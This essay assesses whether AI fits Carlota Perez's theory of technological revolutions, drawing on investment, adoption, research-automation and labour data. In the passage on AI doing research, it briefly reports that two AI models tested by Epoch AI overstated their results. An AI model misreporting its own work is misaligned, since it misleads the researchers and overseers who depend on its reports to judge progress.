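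Perez's argument that ICT is not yet exhausted is weaker. In her usual sequence, a revolution is exhausted after its golden age, so if ICT's golden age has not happened, it seems too early for a sixth revolution. But she also insists that governments can fail to bring a golden age about. If they failed, microprocessors and software would still mature, their markets would still fill up, and investors would still look for something new. A revolution could then run out without a golden age, and we could not infer from the lack of one so far whether the next revolution had begun. Perez gives no date after which a golden age counts as missed.

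### Whether a framework can be wrong

Perez is aware of these difficulties. Her website lists her post on "the pitfalls of historical periodization", and she gives three replies to the charge of hindsight in her published work.

Perez defends her imprecise dates by pointing out that each revolution replaces and modernises one industry after another, so no single year marks the change. That reasonably explains boundaries that might move by five or ten years, but not a turning point that has lasted twice as long as any before it.

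Perez also says that the regularities lie "more in the type of process than in the dates or durations". Burnett defends her on similar lines in *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, writing that the structure repeats because financial capital chases novelty while institutions lag decades behind. The appeal to process is her best reply, because people can investigate the process without agreeing on dates. Gildea, for example, asked whether investors overbuild, and researchers can also ask whether broad prosperity tends to follow reform. But Perez and Ben Thompson agree about the process and still place 2021 in different halves of the surge. A minister deciding whether to let markets experiment or to step in needs to know the phase as well.

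The boldest reply comes from Perez and Murray Leach, who claim that periodisations can't be right or wrong because each scholar divides history to answer a different question. One example they give, without meaning to criticise it, is the periodisation of Markku Wilenius, who uses long waves for forecasting. In 2017 he was already counting a sixth wave, an age of "intelligent, integrated technologies" that overlaps with the deployment of Perez's fifth revolution. If periodisations can't be right or wrong, Wilenius isn't wrong to count six, but Perez can't be right that there are only five. "AI is not a sixth revolution" then becomes advice on how to classify AI rather than a finding about it.

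This reply amounts to conceding the charge about the number of revolutions, but Perez and Murray Leach don't hold to it consistently. They complain that academics and policymakers take the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" for granted with "almost no empirical grounding", which is a strange objection if evidence cannot count against a framework. In 2015 Perez wrote that historical research could "strengthen or question the expected patterns", and that the patterns were reliable enough to guide companies and governments. She needs that stronger position because whether crashes and reforms lead to broad prosperity is a question of fact, even if the number of revolutions may be a matter of convenience.

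### What would count against her view of AI

A crash would not show which placement of AI is right, because it would fit either one and Gildea's figures would lead anyone to expect it. A crash may already have begun. *Dead Load* (Rastogi, 2026) reports that the main index of American chip stocks fell 12.25 percent on 5 November 2026, which left it more than a third below its June peak. A week later, in a conversation published as *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), the economist Paul Krugman was still "surprisingly uncertain" whether AI was a bubble, and his colleague Jared Bernstein said that it probably was.

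Broad prosperity without a crash is possible, and it would be a problem for Perez's theory. Derek Thompson had been "very certain" that AI was a bubble because of her theory, but he changed his mind in March 2026 because revenue was surging along with spending. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue must grow 64 percent a year to cover the data centres companies have committed to for the next two years. If it does, and if wages and living standards then rise widely without a financial crisis or major reform, AI will have produced a golden age in a way Perez says she has never seen.

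Perez's placement of AI within the ICT surge would be hard to defend if the rest of ICT exhausted its potential first. Profits and productivity gains would then shrink in conventional software, phones and networks while continuing to grow in AI. Several software companies' shares fell sharply in early 2026, but share prices reflect investors' fears, and it would take some years of falling profits to show exhaustion. Even then, Perez could say that one part of ICT was replacing another, as diesel replaced steam on the railways without ending the railways. That answer would fail if AI also came to rely on a cheap input other than microelectronics and on a set of industries whose specialists had little use for training in chips or software.

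After a crash, governments might do what Perez asks by reining in finance and steering investment towards green technology. If there were still no broad prosperity thirteen years later, the length of the longest recession on her list, she could no longer blame missing reforms, provided she had said beforehand which reforms would be enough.

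## Whether AI is too fast or too general for the pattern

Someone could accept Perez's account of canals, railways and cars and still doubt that AI will follow the same course. AI may spread so quickly that its surge has no distinct phases. Or it may take on so many kinds of work, including research, that it never matures as earlier technologies did. Both arguments come mostly from general writing on AI and growth, not from critics who address Perez by name. Perez herself started the fullest exchange on them.

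### The second machine age

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT argued in *The Second Machine Age* (2014) that industrial history has only two periods. In the first, which began with the steam engine, machines replaced muscle. In the second, which they thought was just beginning, machines replace brainpower. Between 2016 and 2018, Perez answered them in nine posts in *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*.

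Brynjolfsson and McAfee's case for speed uses a story about a chessboard with one grain of rice on the first square and twice as many on each square after that. The 33rd square, where the second half of the board begins, holds about 4.3 billion grains. They thought digital technology had reached the second half, and they called the present "an inflection point". But the growth rate doesn't change at the 33rd square. Every square on the board holds one more grain than all the earlier squares combined. The quantities do eventually become large enough to matter to the economy, but when that happens depends on what people do with the computing power.

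In her third post, Perez conceded that replacing brainpower is a real break and that the ICT revolution might be the first of a new set. But Brynjolfsson and McAfee had also written that the key building blocks of digital technology were already in place, and she took this as a description of a turning point. The building blocks of the Victorian boom had also been in place by the Great Exhibition of 1851.

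She also said that the sequence recurs because of how people behave under capitalism, not because of "anything intrinsic to the technologies". Managers who have succeeded with one set of practices are slow to give them up. When mass production ran out of improvements in the 1970s, its leading firms bought other companies and moved production to countries with cheaper labour instead of reorganising around computers.

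Perez also made the practical objection that if history has only two machine ages, the only period comparable to ours is the start of industrialisation in England, and we can learn little from a single case. But the usefulness of having more cases isn't evidence that history has more periods. Her claim about behaviour is a stronger argument, because if people cause the delay, faster chips won't shorten it, though this assumes that people will continue to do the adapting.

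### How fast AI is moving

A Financial Times columnist who interviewed Perez in 2025 accepted her cycle but thought investors should consider how AI might differ. The columnist, whose piece also ran in The Irish Times, described the AI build-out as probably the "biggest and fastest rollout of a general-purpose technology in history". Software companies can expand worldwide very quickly, and ChatGPT had reached 700 million weekly users in less than three years.

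Whether AI is too fast for Perez's pattern depends on which kind of speed one means. AI's capabilities are rising fast. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March.

Investment has exceeded expectations. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports spending plans by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totalling as much as $740 billion for the year. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, so the two-year total would be about $1.15 trillion. In August 2025 the Financial Times column forecast $750 billion for the same two years, although it counted only data centres.

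Adoption is harder to measure. Li Xunlei (2026) reported in *The Main Investment Theme Is Still to Embrace the AI Revolution*, an article in Chinese, that China's daily use of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, had grown more than a thousandfold in two years. That is a doubling roughly every ten weeks. But an agent working through a long task uses far more tokens than a person asking a question, so the number of firms that have reorganised their work has surely grown much more slowly. Li, chief economist at Zhongtai International, puts AI's contribution to American growth at only about half a percentage point. He expects the AI cycle to last around fifty years and thinks it is still at an early stage.

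Institutions are the slowest to change. In November 2026, after thirteen years of discussion, governments at a UN conference agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write them. Arms control is an extreme case because rival states have to agree. A single government can reform its welfare system or its banks faster.

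### Why the benefits take decades

In the fourth post of her series, Perez gave examples of the delay between a new technology and its effect on the economy. Canals and water-powered machinery began to spread across Britain in the 1770s but made little difference until after 1800. The railways had their greatest effect after 1851, the engineering industries of the third surge after 1900, and mass production during and after the Second World War. Counted from the big bangs in her chronology, these delays ranged from just over twenty years to just over thirty.

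Factories took a generation to reorganize around electricity. Owners at first used it as they had used steam, with one central source of power, and only later gave each machine its own motor. Perez thinks such changes may have to wait for a new generation of managers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion without using Perez's theory of surges. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. They expect the large economic effects to take decades. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and gave doctors many false alarms. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American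 adults had used generative AI, although it assisted with at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

The survey predates most of the agents that firms use today. Agents may also spread faster than electric motors did, because they can often use the software and documents that a firm already has, whereas factory owners had to rebuild their factories to get the full benefit of electricity. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, partly because it has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

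Even if Patel is right about capability, productivity may not rise automatically. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey made that point about new technology in general, including AI, in an interview (Partridge 2026, *Carl Benedikt Frey*). Agents could also speed up change inside firms without doing much for the institutional change Perez describes. A parliament can use AI to draft a law on banking or unemployment insurance, but its members still have to agree on who pays.

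### A compressed surge

Suppose installation used to take 25 years and institutional change another 10, and that over the course of installation a quarter of all workers lose their jobs and need new ones. Now suppose AI cuts installation to 10 years, while institutional change takes as long as before or, in the last column, longer. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Earlier pace | Fast installation | Fast installation, slower reform |
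|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | 25 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Institutional change | 10 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| Wait for a golden age | 35 years | 20 years | 25 years |
| Share of the wait due to institutions | 29% | 50% | 60% |
| Workers displaced each year of installation | 1% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Installation is 60 percent shorter in the second case, but the wait for a golden age falls by only 43 percent. Workers are displaced at two and a half times the old rate, and those who lose their jobs still wait at least ten years for reform. So the pattern survives, but with a shorter and more disruptive first half, and Perez's advice to governments becomes more urgent.

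The ICT surge suggests that fast technology doesn't guarantee a fast surge. Chips improved exponentially for decades, yet Perez told Lebdioui that the installation period and turning point of this surge had both lasted longer than in any earlier one. Someone who sees AI as the start of a sixth revolution can argue that this applies only to the previous one, but they would still need to explain why institutions that took so long to adjust to computers should adjust quickly to AI.

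Speed would break the pattern only if another revolution arrived before reform was complete. In the last column of the table, reform ends in year 25. If a new revolution began in year 15, governments would still be writing rules for the old one, and the golden age might never start. Perez's theory rules this out because it holds that a new revolution can't begin until the old one is exhausted, but AI that can do research might allow one to begin sooner.

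### A technology with many uses

Generality in its ordinary sense means breadth of use. Economists usually follow Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who in 1995 defined a general-purpose technology by its wide range of uses, its continuing improvement and the innovation it prompts among its users. A better technology encourages users to invent things around it, and their spending gives its producers a reason to improve it again. This cycle can stall if producers and users wait for each other.

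Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, tested AI against this definition and found only a partial match. AI improves quickly and prompts innovation, but they thought economists were stretching a concept meant for individual technologies to cover a whole system. AI needs algorithms, computing power, data and a well-defined problem to work on. The suppliers of these components also differ. For instance, a few large firms dominate chip-making, while data markets are opaque. Vannuccini and Prytkova therefore preferred to call AI a "large technical system" in the making, a term researchers also apply to telephone networks.

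Part of their case is out of date. They wrote in 2021 that AI systems were mostly tied to particular tasks, but one language model can now write software, translate and answer medical questions, which makes it much harder to deny that AI has a wide range of uses. Their point about infrastructure has held up better, since they already saw high set-up costs and concentrated market power pushing AI towards becoming infrastructure like the internet.

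This partly supports Perez. She also thinks that no single technology can transform an economy, and much of the system that Vannuccini and Prytkova describe, including its chips and networks, is ICT. But they also give some support to people who see a new cluster forming around AI, because they treat it as infrastructure.

AI's breadth alone doesn't make it an exception to Perez's pattern. She points out that plastics also had "near-infinite uses", and they fitted inside the age of oil and cars. That is a good answer to objections based on the number of uses, but it doesn't cover AI that does research, which could help people invent its replacement in a way that nylon never did.

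### If AI does the research

AI that could invent new products and methods might keep postponing the moment when a surge's main industries mature together and investors look elsewhere. It might also produce the next set of technologies while the current set is still growing. Surges would then merge, and asking whether AI belongs to the fifth or the sixth would make little sense.

The Financial Times column raised a mild version of this argument. AI is speeding up work in biotechnology, robotics and materials science, so AI companies might use their lead to become drug developers or carmakers. Luohan Academy's *Frontier Dialogue #17* (2025), the programme for an event where Perez gave a keynote, makes a larger claim. The hosts wrote that earlier revolutions came from people's use of external resources, whereas AI can push beyond human physical and cognitive limits. They did not explain why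 that would change how a revolution spreads.

AI already does a substantial share of the work at the companies that develop it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of those to write code for serving models to users.

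These figures measure how much AI helps with research that people mostly choose and organise. Epoch AI, a research group, tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about AI's ability to invent.

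One test of one kind of invention can't settle the question, particularly when Anthropic's figure rose so far in six months. Forecasters disagree widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Patel published, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. That would be 69 years after Intel's microprocessor, longer than the 63-year maximum between big bangs on Perez's list. On that estimate, governments have about fourteen years before full automation, roughly as long as the longest turning-point recession she counts.

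Perez does not appear to have answered this argument in print. She comes closest in her 2024 essay, where she treats AI as a possible forerunner of the next revolution, as steel once was.

Her theory suggests a fuller reply, though she has not made it herself. In the fifth post of her series, she wrote that consumers' habits, regulations and policies adapt to the existing revolution, which prevents the next one from emerging until the existing one is spent. Inventions can therefore exist for a long time before they transform anything. Computers were available in the 1950s and 1960s, but they became central to a revolution only after the microprocessor made them cheap. If AI produced inventions ten times as fast, it might simply take longer for firms, customers and regulators to be ready for most of them.

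This reply is convincing for a new drug, which needs clinical trials, or a new kind of power station. It is less convincing for software and AI itself, where a company can use an invention within days and may not need anyone else to reorganise. The boundary between surges would therefore probably blur first in computing, while industries that build physical things or need regulators' approval would stay closer to the old pattern.

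### If AI replaces labour

A golden age, in Perez's sense, needs some way of spreading income. After the Second World War, income spread mostly through wages, and the new factories were not the main source of new jobs. American manufacturing employment grew by less than 30 percent during the boom, while trade, government and services expanded much more to serve the new suburban way of life.

Wages rose in these slower-moving sectors too. Perez compared carmaking with retail between 1947 and 1970 and found that the gap in wages was much smaller than the gap in productivity, so shop workers could also afford cars and refrigerators. Economists usually explain this by competition for workers. If car factories pay more, shops have to raise wages to keep their staff, even if each assistant serves no more customers than before. This competition stops raising shop wages if the advanced industries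 no longer need many people, and it fails completely if machines can do the shop work too.

Early signs are compatible with either outcome. Li reports that the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20 percent in 2025, and that Nvidia, worth more than $5 trillion, employs only about 30,000 people. But Perez expects job losses and concentrated wealth in the first half of any surge. The richest 1 percent of American taxpayers received nearly 25 percent of income in the 1920s and again in the 2000s, and government policy brought their share down after the first peak.

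Brynjolfsson and McAfee had suggested that information technology would eliminate both factory and service jobs. Perez replied "Of course", and said that new jobs would have to come in new areas. She proposed that governments make it worthwhile to invest in health, care, education, creative work, maintenance and recycling. In her view, technology leaves a wide range of choices open. Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and the Keynesian democracies used mass production to build very different societies.

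This is a good reply to people who think AI's effects are inevitable, but it doesn't show that enough paid work will remain if AI and robots can also teach, care for people and make repairs at lower cost. In that case, governments could tax the owners of AI and pay everyone an income. Perez offers some precedent for this when she notes that American businesses tolerated a top tax rate above 90 percent in the 1950s because the money came back to them as demand. Extending her point from wages to a general income is again a reconstruction, although her website lists interviews in which she discussed basic income.

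The harder problem is political. Perez told Lebdioui that capitalism has had to share its gains to keep the peace, find enough customers and secure a supply of skills. AI that replaced most labour would remove the need for workers' skills and much of the bargaining power that unions had after the war. Workers may also matter less as customers, because Perez expects a golden age of ICT to depend more on demand for equipment, infrastructure and high-tech services, much of which businesses can buy from one another. Fear of unrest would remain, but she says rulers have sometimes responded to unrest by blaming scapegoats instead of making reforms.
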